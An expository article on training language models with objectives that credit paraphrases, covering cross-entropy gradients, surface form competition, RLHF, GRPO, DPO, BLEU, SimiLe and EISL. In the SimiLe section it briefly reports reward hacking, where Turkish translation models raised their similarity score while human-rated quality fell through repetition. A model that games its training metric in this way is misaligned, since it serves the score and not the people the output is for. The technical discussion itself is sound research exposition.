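# Training language models on meaning or on exact wording: paraphrase-tolerant objectives in alignment

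## Exact wording and equivalent meaning as training targets

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can produce text by drawing from those probabilities. Developers train nearly all such models by raising the probability of the exact words in existing text, though many other wordings would often serve a reader just as well. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all answer the same question, but a training example normally contains only one of them. Paraphrase-tolerant objectives are losses or rewards that also give credit for the others. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) cites attempts from as early as 2016, and researchers now also apply the idea to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Whether the extra credit brings a model's outputs closer to what people want has to be tested, and depends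 on some details of how training works.

### Tokens, next-token prediction and fine-tuning

A model handles text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word takes several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one number for every item in the vocabulary, its logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

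The probability of a whole text y after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Next-token prediction trains the model to make that product large for text that people (or other models) actually wrote. The exact-token loss, which textbooks call cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the product:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

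The next-token cross-entropy loss on a text reaches zero only if the model gives every token probability 1. Each term is conditioned on the preceding tokens of the text, not on the model's own output. So if the text opens with "Paris", any probability the model puts on "The" as the first token of a full-sentence answer raises the loss, however good the rest of that sentence would have been.

Pretraining applies this loss to a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies it to example outputs, such as good answers to users' questions. The correct output given in an example is called its reference. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but with different data and learning rates one to two orders of magnitude smaller. Developers also mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the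 sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions. SFT datasets are also far smaller. Lambert puts the useful amount at around a million prompts, and notes that soon after ChatGPT's release, sets of some 10,000 human-written examples were state of the art.

### What one update does to a synonym

*Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual complaint against this loss with an example. If the reference word is "mother", a model that predicts "mom" incurs the same kind of loss as a model that predicts a wrong word. A small calculation makes the complaint exact. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and models A and B give "mother" the same probability but divide the rest differently between the other two words. The gradient on a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises, and training moves each logit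 in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient.

| | mother (reference) | mom | father | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.204 |
| Model A, gradient | −0.70 | +0.60 | +0.10 | |
| Model B, probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.204 |
| Model B, gradient | −0.70 | +0.10 | +0.60 | |

The loss is −log 0.30 = 1.204 in both cases, using natural logarithms, although model A puts 0.90 of its probability on words for a female parent and model B only 0.40. The gradient for the reference token is its probability minus 1, and the gradient for every other token is that token's probability. *SRFT* (2025) derives the same rule for language models. In model A, the gradient pushing "mom" down is six times as large as the one pushing "father" down, because "mom" had six times the probability.

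Moving the logits by exactly one gradient changes model A's probabilities to about 0.59 for "mother", 0.32 for "mom" and 0.09 for "father". This is only an illustration, since real training changes millions of shared weights. Of the 0.29 that "mother" gains, 0.28 comes from "mom", so the probability of the right meaning barely moves, from 0.90 to 0.91. In model B, the same step takes nearly all the gain from "father" and raises the probability of the right meaning from 0.40 to 0.68. The exact-token loss is therefore useful in model B, but in model A it mostly shifts probability from one good word to another.

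Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, rewrite the loss as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and receives rewards. In their derivation, the reference token receives a reward of 1/p, where p is its current probability, and every other token receives zero. "Mom" and "father" thus receive the same reward, and their probabilities fall only because all probabilities must sum to 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) starts from the same equivalence and attributes unstable training to the factor 1/p, which becomes huge when the reference's wording is improbable. This concern seems somewhat overstated at the level of the logits. The model produces a token of probability p with frequency p, which cancels the 1/p, so the push on the reference's logit is 1 − p and never exceeds 1. The push is still strongest where the reference uses wording the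 model would hardly ever have produced.

### Whole corpora and single references

The calculation covers a single text, and a model trains on many. Suppose that in a given kind of context writers use "mother" 60% of the time and "mom" 40%. If the model gives "mother" the probability q and "mom" the remainder, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.673. It is 0.984 at q = 0.9 and grows without limit as q approaches 1. At q = 0.6, each "mother" still raises the logit for "mother" by 0.4 and each "mom" lowers it by 0.6, but "mother" appears six times in ten and "mom" four, so the updates cancel on average. A model that minimises the exact-token loss over such a corpus therefore keeps both words, in the proportions in which people use them.

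In general, the average exact-token loss equals a constant, set by how varied the data are, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that SFT is mass-covering, meaning that the loss heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something in the data. This is nearly the opposite of insisting on one wording. The proportions of different wordings also depend on context, so a model can learn that "mother" suits an obituary and "mom" a text message. A loss that treated the two words as one would discard that information.

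Experiments also support the reply. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained only on tokens assign sensible probabilities to meanings. They drew many answers to each question, used a strong language model to reduce each answer to a short canonical form, and took the share of the most common form as the tested model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, base models (those with pretraining only) that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. They argue that a model that is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could lower its loss by taking some probability from every string with the favoured meaning, and that pretraining should already have found such an easy improvement. They prove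 one of the three steps in this argument in full and weaker versions of the other two. The results show that a token-level loss can teach a model about meanings, although they don't show how the model divides a meaning's total probability among wordings. The calibration broke down in models that had gone through instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, and when base models reasoned step by step before answering.

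In SFT, the pressure towards one wording arises because a prompt usually appears with only one reference. The data's proportions for that prompt are then 100% and 0%, so the loss is lowest when the reference has probability 1 and every paraphrase has probability 0. *SED-SFT* (2026) attributes this to the loss, which it says drives the model to converge "along the single correct path". The claim is right for one prompt with one reference, but the calculation above shows why it does not hold for cross-entropy in general. On a first pass through the data, a model cannot predict which of two usual wordings a new example will contain, so it does best by matching their frequencies. By the tenth pass, it can reproduce the example from memory. Small datasets are easier to memorize and contain fewer other examples that would pull the probabilities back towards ordinary usage.

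Measurements over repeated passes through the training data, or epochs, fit this account. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that the average entropy of a model's outputs, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.227 nats after 1 epoch to 0.120 after 5.8 across three training runs, though the decline was not steady in one of them. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models reached near-perfect memorisation after 16 epochs whether they trained on 200 examples or 3,200, so repetition mattered more than the size of the set, at least within that range.

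Memorised wording did not always come with worse answers. In the same experiments, many epochs on few examples gave better benchmark results than one epoch on more examples, even though the model was overfitting by the standard measures. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a model that still got more than 70% of its final answers right after 20 epochs, although its perplexity on unseen references had climbed to 16, meaning that their tokens had a typical probability of one in sixteen. Such a model does tend to lose variety. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that fine-tuning with cross-entropy often reduces the diversity of outputs well below that of the pretrained model.

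If single references are the trouble, training on several outputs per prompt should help without any change to the loss. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured how well the gains transferred to twelve tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, with several for many problems, came close to reinforcement learning, and SFT on about 138,000 solutions, most of which ended in a wrong answer, matched or slightly exceeded it. The solutions differed in method as well as wording, so the experiment is better evidence about single references than about paraphrase. Still, changing only the data closed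 a gap that many had attributed to the SFT loss.

A wide spread of probability is not good in itself, however. Wu and colleagues also pretrained models with modified rewards that made the distribution either flatter or more concentrated. The concentrated versions were the better starting point for later reinforcement learning on mathematics, contrary to the common intuition that a more varied distribution helps a model explore. Token-level entropy measures cannot distinguish probability spread over equivalent wordings from probability spread over mistakes.

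### Surface form competition

The different wordings of an answer share its probability, so each can look less likely than the answer really is. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. In one of its examples, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. As a result, "puddle" can get a higher probability than the right option. In another example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switches to "Canada" if the first option is written as "U.S. of A."

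One remedy rescores the answer options without changing the model. It divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that an option is not penalized for being a rare phrase. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

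Better accuracy does not prove that competition between wordings caused the errors. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the amount of competition as the probability of all wordings that mean the same as an option, minus the probability of the option as printed, summed over the options. Nobody can list every synonym, but this total cannot exceed the probability that falls outside the listed options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, and the model's choice would not change. When the prompt included the options and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions on any of three datasets. Higher probability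 on the listed options did not reliably mean higher accuracy, and for some models accuracy dropped.

The effect does harm when someone uses the probability of one particular string. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a model that simply generates an answer will usually do fine, as long as most of its probability lies on valid strings. The exact-token loss, however, uses the probability of a single string, the reference, and the prompt normally doesn't indicate how the reference will be worded.

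### When two texts mean the same

If the reference is "mother", a definition of equivalent meaning should accept "mom" and reject "father". One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and two texts are semantically equivalent, in a given context, if each entails the other. By this definition, "my mother called" is equivalent to "my mom called". It also entails "a parent called", but the two are not equivalent because "a parent called" does not entail "my mother called". An objective that rewarded any answer entailed by the reference would therefore encourage vague answers.

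It is easy to adopt a looser notion of equivalence. Iyer and colleagues describe sets of synonyms that group "cake" with "pie" and "cookie", although neither "I baked a cake" nor "I baked a pie" implies the other. Such words are related, and either would be plausible in many sentences, but a model that swaps them changes the meaning.

The definition mentions context because the same two strings can be equivalent in one context but not in another. "Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" are equivalent as answers to a question about France's capital, but not as answers to "Where were you born?" On its own, "Paris" asserts nothing. The function that Nakkiran and colleagues use to group answers by meaning therefore takes both the question and the answer as inputs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a sticker that "can be placed here" can equally be "positioned", "attached" or "put"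 there, but "attached" cannot replace "placed" in a sentence about a runner who placed third. Sometimes the user asks for specific wording, as with quotations, names and computer code, and tone can matter to a reader even when two texts entail each other.

Once equivalence is defined, the probability of a meaning C is the sum of p(z | x) over all texts z in C, and a loss of −log P(C | x) would not depend on wording. This loss is 0.105 for model A above and 0.916 for model B, a difference that the exact-token loss does not capture. For whole sentences, the sum has too many terms to compute. Every practical method replaces it with something easier to compute, such as a list of synonyms, a similarity score or another model's output, and is subject to the replacement's errors.

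### Where tolerance can enter

Training data can allow for paraphrase by pairing one prompt with several wordings of its answer. Hou and colleagues' experiment is of this type, except that its answers differ in method rather than wording. The token loss can also allow for paraphrase by giving some credit to "mom" where the reference has "mother", as losses over sets of synonyms do. The remaining places to add tolerance are a reward on whole outputs, the penalty that keeps the model from drifting during training, and the final check that decides whether an answer is correct, all of which need some additional machinery.

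In reinforcement learning the language model is the policy, a rule for choosing outputs. It generates rollouts, complete outputs of its own, and receives a score for each. The score can come from a reward model, which developers train on comparisons between two outputs. In the usual version, which Lambert sets out, the reward model gives a prompt x and an output y a number r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

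P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

Training minimises −log P over the recorded choices, where P is the probability the model assigns to each choice. The score r applies to the whole output, so two paraphrases can both score highly and no token has to match a reference. But the model learns r from examples, so it may still score two paraphrases differently.

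A policy that chases such a score without restraint can end in text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty and maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ the model it started from and β the weight of the penalty. This term works on wording. Suppose π₀ is model A, and training shifts it from 0.30 for "mother" and 0.60 for "mom" to 0.60 and 0.30, with "father" still at 0.10. The probability of the right meaning has not moved, yet the divergence is 0.6 log 2 − 0.3 log 2 = 0.208, and the policy pays β times that. A reward that ignores wording can therefore sit beside a penalty that does not.

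Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to turn scores into updates. For each prompt the policy produces a group of rollouts (eight in Hou and colleagues' experiments), and each rollout's score counts only relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … rₙ)) / std(r₁ … rₙ)

GRPO makes a rollout more probable if its advantage A is positive and less probable if A is negative. For each token, it maximises the smaller of w × A and clip(w) × A, minus the KL penalty. The ratio w is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy generated the rollout. The clip function keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε so that one batch cannot move the policy far.

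In GRPO, the choice of check affects which answers the update discourages. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the four rollouts are "Paris", "It's Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome". If only an exact match earns a point, the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and the update pushes down "It's Paris" as much as "Lyon". If a judge (a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference) accepts both correct answers, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group whose rollouts all score the same provides no learning signal, so the loss of variety in SFT can make GRPO less effective. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, the model with 5.8 epochs of prior SFT lost a further 78% of its entropy during GRPO and finished behind models that had trained for fewer epochs.

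Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the rollouts and the separate reward model. It takes pairs of outputs, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

with all probabilities conditional on the prompt. The gradient, as *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) decomposes it, is the preferred output's part minus the rejected output's part, scaled by β and by a factor that shrinks once the policy separates the pair well. DPO needs no single correct answer, but it still works on the exact tokens of the two outputs. A paraphrase of y⁺ gains only through whatever the model generalises, and if y⁺ and y⁻ say the same thing, the only lesson available is one about wording.

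### Scores for similarity and measures of intent

A reward or a final check may also compare the output directly with a reference. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared word sequences. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the standard formula:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ), n = 1 to 4

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, wₙ is a weight (normally ¼), and BP is a brevity penalty. For a reference of r words and an output of c words, BP equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. With several references, a match with any of them counts. ROUGE is a family of related scores that measure recall, the share of the reference's word sequences that the output contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order.

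If the reference is "my mother called early this morning", the false output "my father called early this morning" matches 5 of 6 words, 3 of 5 word pairs, 2 of 4 three-word sequences and 1 of 3 four-word sequences, for a BLEU of 0.54. The faithful paraphrase "my mom phoned early this morning" shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is zero without a smoothing term. ROUGE-L recall is also higher for the false sentence, at 5/6 against 4/6. Longer texts or more references reduce the effect.

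Embedding similarity does not depend on shared words. An encoder represents each text as a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore applies this idea to individual words. It represents each word by a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence, pairs the word with its most similar counterpart in the other text, and averages the cosines. Such scores can recognise "mom" as close to "mother", but they measure degrees of relatedness, and "father" is also closely related to "mother". Zhang and colleagues had to choose a threshold, a cosine of 0.75, above which a word counted as a synonym in its context. Testing for entailment in both directions does not require such a threshold.

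Judging whether any of this serves people requires a measure independent of the training score. The most common is pairwise preference, in which people see two outputs for the same prompt and pick one. These choices are easy to collect, but they also reflect things other than meaning. In a sample of about 900 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge anonymous models, Chang and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer matched the human choice 65.1% of the time. Rating single outputs on a scale can separate accuracy from fluency or tone, but raters use scales differently. Task success, such as a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests, is the hardest measure to dispute and works only for tasks with a checkable result. Zhang and colleagues also use human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Those ratings test whether a model's vectors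 agree with people's sense of meaning, but a model could do well on them without giving anyone a better answer.

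## Machine translation: losses that give credit for paraphrases

Machine translation gave researchers an early reason to look for alternatives to the exact-token loss. A training corpus normally contains only one translation of each sentence, but a sentence can have billions of valid translations, according to work cited in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues, 2020). Between 2015 and 2021, researchers either changed the text the model learns to reproduce or had the model generate translations and scored them. Their models were far smaller than current ones, and the work is now mostly of historical interest.

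### Spreading the target over several wordings

Translation systems of the time already used label smoothing, which takes a small share of the target probability from the reference token and divides it equally among all other tokens. If the reference word is "mother", "mom" and "carpet" get the same target probability.

Reward-augmented maximum likelihood spreads the credit over whole sentences. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, replace the reference y* with a target y drawn at random with probability

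q(y | y*) = exp(r(y, y*) / τ) / Z

and apply the exact-token loss to y. Here r is a reward for similarity to the reference, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and τ controls how far the targets spread. At τ = 0 only the reference remains. The optimum is the same as in reinforcement learning with reward r and a bonus for varied outputs, but the targets come from a fixed distribution, so the model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

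In the translation experiments, r was minus the number of substituted words, so "my mom called", "my father called" and "my carpet called" all score the same against "my mother called". With a target vocabulary of 80,000 words, nearly all the substitutions must have been nonsense. Average BLEU for English to French still rose from 36.50 to 36.91. In speech recognition, where the method also inserted and deleted sounds, the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.9% at a setting that altered almost every target. Random substitutions can't teach a model which words are synonyms. The gains more likely came from lowering the probability the model assigns to each reference, as label smoothing does.

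Lukasik, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems*, used real sentences as the extra targets. For each reference, they took the 100 closest sentences in the training data, as measured by the embeddings of a pretrained encoder named BERT, and kept the five with the highest BLEU against the reference. The loss is

−log p(y* | x) − (α/5) Σ log p(y′ | x)

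where x is the source sentence and the sum runs over the five neighbours y′. With the better of two values of α for each language, BLEU was 29.99 for English to German, 22.82 for Czech and 40.82 for French, against 28.72, 21.47 and 39.87 with ordinary label smoothing.

Some of the neighbours are not paraphrases. For "Yesterday, he scored a 94 on his final", the first neighbour is "He had 94 points in the final test yesterday", but the second is about a child who scored 9 points on the Apgar test, a health check for newborns. The loss treats the second as a translation too, although at α = 0.1 it has only a fiftieth of the reference's weight. When Lukasik and colleagues left out the BLEU filter, the method no longer improved on the baseline. Evidently, closeness in the embedding space was not enough to find usable translations without also checking for overlap in wording.

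Simulated multiple reference training, the method of Khayrallah and colleagues, generates the alternatives with a paraphraser, a separate model that rewords English sentences. At each position the paraphraser, which has the reference as its input, gives a probability to every possible next token, and the translation model learns to match those probabilities. The method then draws one of the tokens and both models continue from it. The loss at position i is

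−Σᵥ p_para(v | y*, y′₁ … y′ᵢ₋₁) log p(v | x, y′₁ … y′ᵢ₋₁)

where y′ is the paraphrase drawn so far. As with the exact-token loss on a varied corpus, the model does best by reproducing the proportions of the different wordings. In training, this loss and the ordinary one each applied half of the time.

On twelve small corpora, with 8,000 to 47,000 sentence pairs each, the method raised BLEU by between 1.2 and 7.0 points. The largest gain was for Indonesian, from 5.3 to 12.3, which is still a low score. For Bengali, the gain was 3.7 points with 25,000 sentence pairs, 0.8 with 100,000 and a statistically insignificant 0.1 with 132,000. This fits the earlier argument that a large corpus already shows a model many wordings. Adding one fixed paraphrase of each reference to the data helped less and lowered BLEU on two of the twelve corpora. Training with the method took about three times as long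 as with the ordinary loss. BLEU with one reference per test sentence also penalizes good paraphrases, so the scores may understate the benefit, but there were no human ratings to check this.

### Minimum risk training

All three methods decide on the targets without looking at what the model itself would produce. Minimum risk training scores the model's own translations instead. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it from older statistical systems. For a source sentence x with reference y*, one update works as follows:

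1. The model generates a set of candidate translations. Shen and colleagues drew 100 per sentence, one word at a time, removed duplicates and added the reference to the set.
2. A metric compares each candidate u with the reference and gives it a cost c(u), for example 1 − BLEU.
3. The candidates' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so that q(u) = p(u | x) / Σ p(u′ | x), with the sum over the set.
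4. The expected cost, or risk, is R = Σ q(u) c(u), and the update changes the model's parameters to lower it.

The gradient of R on the log-probability of a candidate is q(u) × (c(u) − R). Training therefore raises candidates whose c(u) is below the average and lowers those whose c(u) is above it, much as GRPO does with its advantages. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose c(u) values are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5 (the negative of a similarity score, so lower is better). If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk is −0.50. The gradients are −0.10, +0.10 and 0, so the update moves probability from the second candidate to the first and leaves the third alone. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk would fall to −0.83.

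The metric only has to return a number and doesn't need a gradient, so developers can in principle train directly on any measure of quality they trust, including counts of matching words, which have no gradient. They nearly always chose BLEU, and Shen and colleagues had found that training on BLEU worked best even when other metrics were used for the final scoring.

### SimiLe: similarity in place of BLEU

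Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, kept minimum risk training but replaced BLEU with a score named SimiLe. They argued that BLEU penalizes synonyms and often gives many different candidates the same score.

Suppose the reference is "my mother called early this morning" and the model has two candidates, each with probability 0.5. One replaces "mother" with "mom" and the other replaces it with "father". Both differ from the reference only in that word, so they have the same BLEU score. Each candidate's loss, which is one minus its score, therefore equals the average, so both gradients are zero and training favours neither translation. Now suppose a similarity score gives the first candidate 0.95 and the second 0.80. The losses are 0.05 and 0.20, the average is 0.125, and the gradients are −0.0375 and +0.0375, which moves probability towards "mom". A continuous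 score also rewards a partly correct translation for getting closer to the reference, even before any more of its word sequences match.

To check this, Wieting and colleagues compared pairs of candidate translations of the same German sentence. The two scores differed in 99.0% of pairs under SimiLe, with an average gap of 4.8 points, and in 85.1% under BLEU, with an average gap of 4.3. BLEU's flatness therefore affects about one pair in seven, so it probably explains only part of SimiLe's advantage. Training on SimiLe also reduced the BLEU loss on held-out German sentences faster, and further, than training on BLEU itself, which is more direct evidence that SimiLe guides training better.

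The similarity score comes from a very simple encoder. It has one 300-dimensional vector for each subword token, and the vector for a sentence is the average of its tokens' vectors. The score, SIM, is the cosine between the vectors of the candidate and the reference. Wieting and colleagues trained the encoder on 16.77 million pairs of English paraphrases from ParaNMT, a corpus that two of them had built earlier. It pairs the English side of a Czech–English corpus with machine translations of the Czech side. They kept only pairs that were close in meaning but shared few three-word sequences. For a pair s and s′ the training loss is

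max(0, δ − cos(g(s), g(s′)) + cos(g(s), g(t)))

where g is the encoder, δ a fixed margin and t the most similar sentence to be found in a large batch of other examples. The loss is zero once s is closer to its paraphrase than to t by at least the margin.

Since the encoder takes an average, word order makes no difference to it. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same vector, although neither entails the other. Wieting and colleagues acknowledge that SIM does not capture fluency, and therefore kept the token loss in the objective with a weight γ of 0.2 to 0.4:

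L = γ × token loss + (1 − γ) × R

The models had also trained on the token loss for up to 200 epochs before the ten epochs of this combined stage. The pressure to reproduce one wording therefore weakened only late in training and never disappeared. That pressure was also useful, because SIM alone does not reward putting words in the right order.

SIM also failed to control length. Trained on it alone, models learned to write long sentences, often with repeated words. BLEU has the opposite problem, hence its brevity penalty. A penalty only on outputs longer than the reference turned out to favour short ones, so the final version penalizes any difference:

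SimiLe = LP^0.25 × SIM, where LP = exp(1 − longer length / shorter length)

For a six-word reference, a nine-word output keeps 88% of its similarity score and a twelve-word output keeps 78%. This discourages padding, but it also lowers the score of an accurate paraphrase that is shorter or longer than the reference.

SIM measured translation quality somewhat better than BLEU. On a 2015 test set, its rank correlation with human judgments of individual translations was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for BLEU and 0.59 for METEOR, another established metric. These figures come from the September 2019 version of the paper. In the conference version from that summer, Wieting and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.13 for BLEU, which made the case for replacing it look much stronger than it was.

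### Automatic scores and human ratings

The main experiments covered translation into English from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish, with about 208,000 to 284,000 training pairs per language. The baselines were a model trained with only the token loss and a model trained with minimum risk training on BLEU. Translators rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 by how well each output conveyed the information in the reference.

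| Source language | BLEU, token loss | BLEU, trained on BLEU | BLEU, trained on SimiLe | Rating, token loss | Rating, trained on BLEU | Rating, trained on SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

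Training on SimiLe gave the best BLEU in all four languages, and also the best SIM (77.52 for German, against 76.28 after training on BLEU and 76.19 with the token loss). A loss that was half BLEU and half SimiLe gave results between those of training on either alone. The gain in BLEU is the more convincing result, because training on SimiLe did not optimise BLEU.

The human ratings support a narrower claim. SimiLe had the highest average in three languages, but its lead over the token loss was statistically significant only for Russian. Its lead over training on BLEU was significant for German and Russian, and fell just short of significance for Czech (p = 0.06). A rating of 1 means that the topic is the same but the meaning is different, and a rating of 2 means that some key information is different. Nearly all the averages are close to 1, so most translations were poor whichever objective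 was used in training.

For Turkish, the system with the best BLEU and the best SIM got the worst human rating, significantly below both baselines. Wieting and colleagues found that repetition was a serious problem there. For the reference "We are talking about the 21st century: servants", the SimiLe model wrote "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants". Turkish had the weakest starting model, and they suggest that SimiLe needs a starting model of a certain quality. This seems plausible, because an encoder that only averages words needs candidates that are already reasonably grammatical, and a weak model produces fewer of them. The result is also an early case of reward hacking, since the score rose while the quality it was meant to measure fell. Training on BLEU had a similar but weaker effect, raising BLEU in German and Czech while the average human rating fell slightly.

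In one German example, BLEU scored a false translation above a correct one, while SIM ranked them the other way. The reference was "All that stuff sure does take a toll." The BLEU-trained model wrote "None of this takes a toll", which means the opposite and scored 26.0 on BLEU and 54.5 on SIM. The SimiLe-trained model wrote "All of this is certain to take its toll", which scored 18.9 on BLEU and 77.2 on SIM. The SimiLe models were also more accurate on numbers, symbols and names, but no better on words like "the". This emphasis on content words can still produce bad translations. For "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued:", only the SimiLe model included the name, but it wrote "There are no Dr. Caglar", which the raters gave a 0.

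### Matching phrases wherever they occur

Two years later, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to get some of the same tolerance without a separate encoder or a large set of candidates, using the edit-invariant sequence loss (EISL). In *Don't Take It Literally*, they note that "a cat is on the red blanket" and "on the red blanket there is a cat" share whole phrases in different places. If the first sentence is the reference, the exact-token loss counts the second as wrong from its first word.

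EISL divides the reference into all its sequences of n words. For each sequence, it computes the probability gₖ that the model would produce those words starting at position k, for every possible k, given what the model has written before that point. The loss for the sequence is approximately

−Σₖ wₖ log gₖ

and the total is an average over the sequences, usually for several values of n. The weights wₖ are larger where gₖ is larger, with some randomness so that the model can try other positions. Without such weights, the loss would push the model to put the same phrase everywhere. "On the red blanket" can then earn credit at the beginning of the output as well as the end. If n is the length of the whole reference, only one position is left and EISL becomes the ordinary cross-entropy.

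This tolerance covers word order and local errors but not synonyms. "Mom" gets no credit where the reference has "mother", because the words still have to match. EISL can also be too tolerant when n is small. At n = 1, it mostly checks which words are present, as SimiLe's encoder does.

Liu and colleagues tested the loss on deliberately damaged references. They took 29,000 German–English pairs and shuffled words in the English references, repeated them, replaced them with a blank token, or did all three, but left the test references clean. All models started from BART, a pretrained model, and trained first with cross-entropy. The EISL models then switched to a loss on single words and word pairs, weighted 0.8 to 0.2.

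On clean or slightly damaged references, EISL and cross-entropy gave similar BLEU scores. As the damage increased, cross-entropy's score fell much faster. When all three kinds of noise exceeded about 30% each, cross-entropy and a reinforcement learning baseline failed completely, while the EISL model still had a high BLEU. When half of the words in the references were repeated, the cross-entropy model learned to repeat words, while the EISL model almost entirely avoided doing so. EISL also did better on real noisy web text, and its lead grew with the amount of data. BLEURT, an existing metric trained to predict human ratings, gave the same ordering.

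These results show that EISL keeps models from learning errors in the references. They are weaker evidence that it helps with paraphrases, because a shuffled sentence is not a paraphrase, and EISL brought little gain on clean references, where the only issue is that other wordings are possible. EISL also helped models that produce all the words of a translation at once and so have trouble placing phrases. It raised one such model's BLEU score from 9.12 to 15.46 on English to German, but for models that revise their output, the difference disappeared with more rounds of revision. The human evaluation used a different task, rewriting restaurant reviews to have the opposite sentiment. Three annotators compared outputs for 100 sentences. They preferred the version with EISL 30.7% of the time and the version without it 22.0% of the time, and otherwise rated the two equal.

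### What limited these methods and what changed

Generating candidates took a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues needed up to 100 per sentence. Wieting and colleagues managed with eight, but still considered the method computationally demanding and used it only for a final stage of training. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) describes minimum risk training with the same workaround, using a limited number of candidates instead of all possible translations. Later work mostly accepted the extra computation. GRPO also generates a group of outputs for every prompt, and developers now use it routinely on models thousands of times larger. EISL and the methods that change the target avoid most of this computation, but the methods that change the target cannot respond to mistakes that appear only in the model's own outputs.

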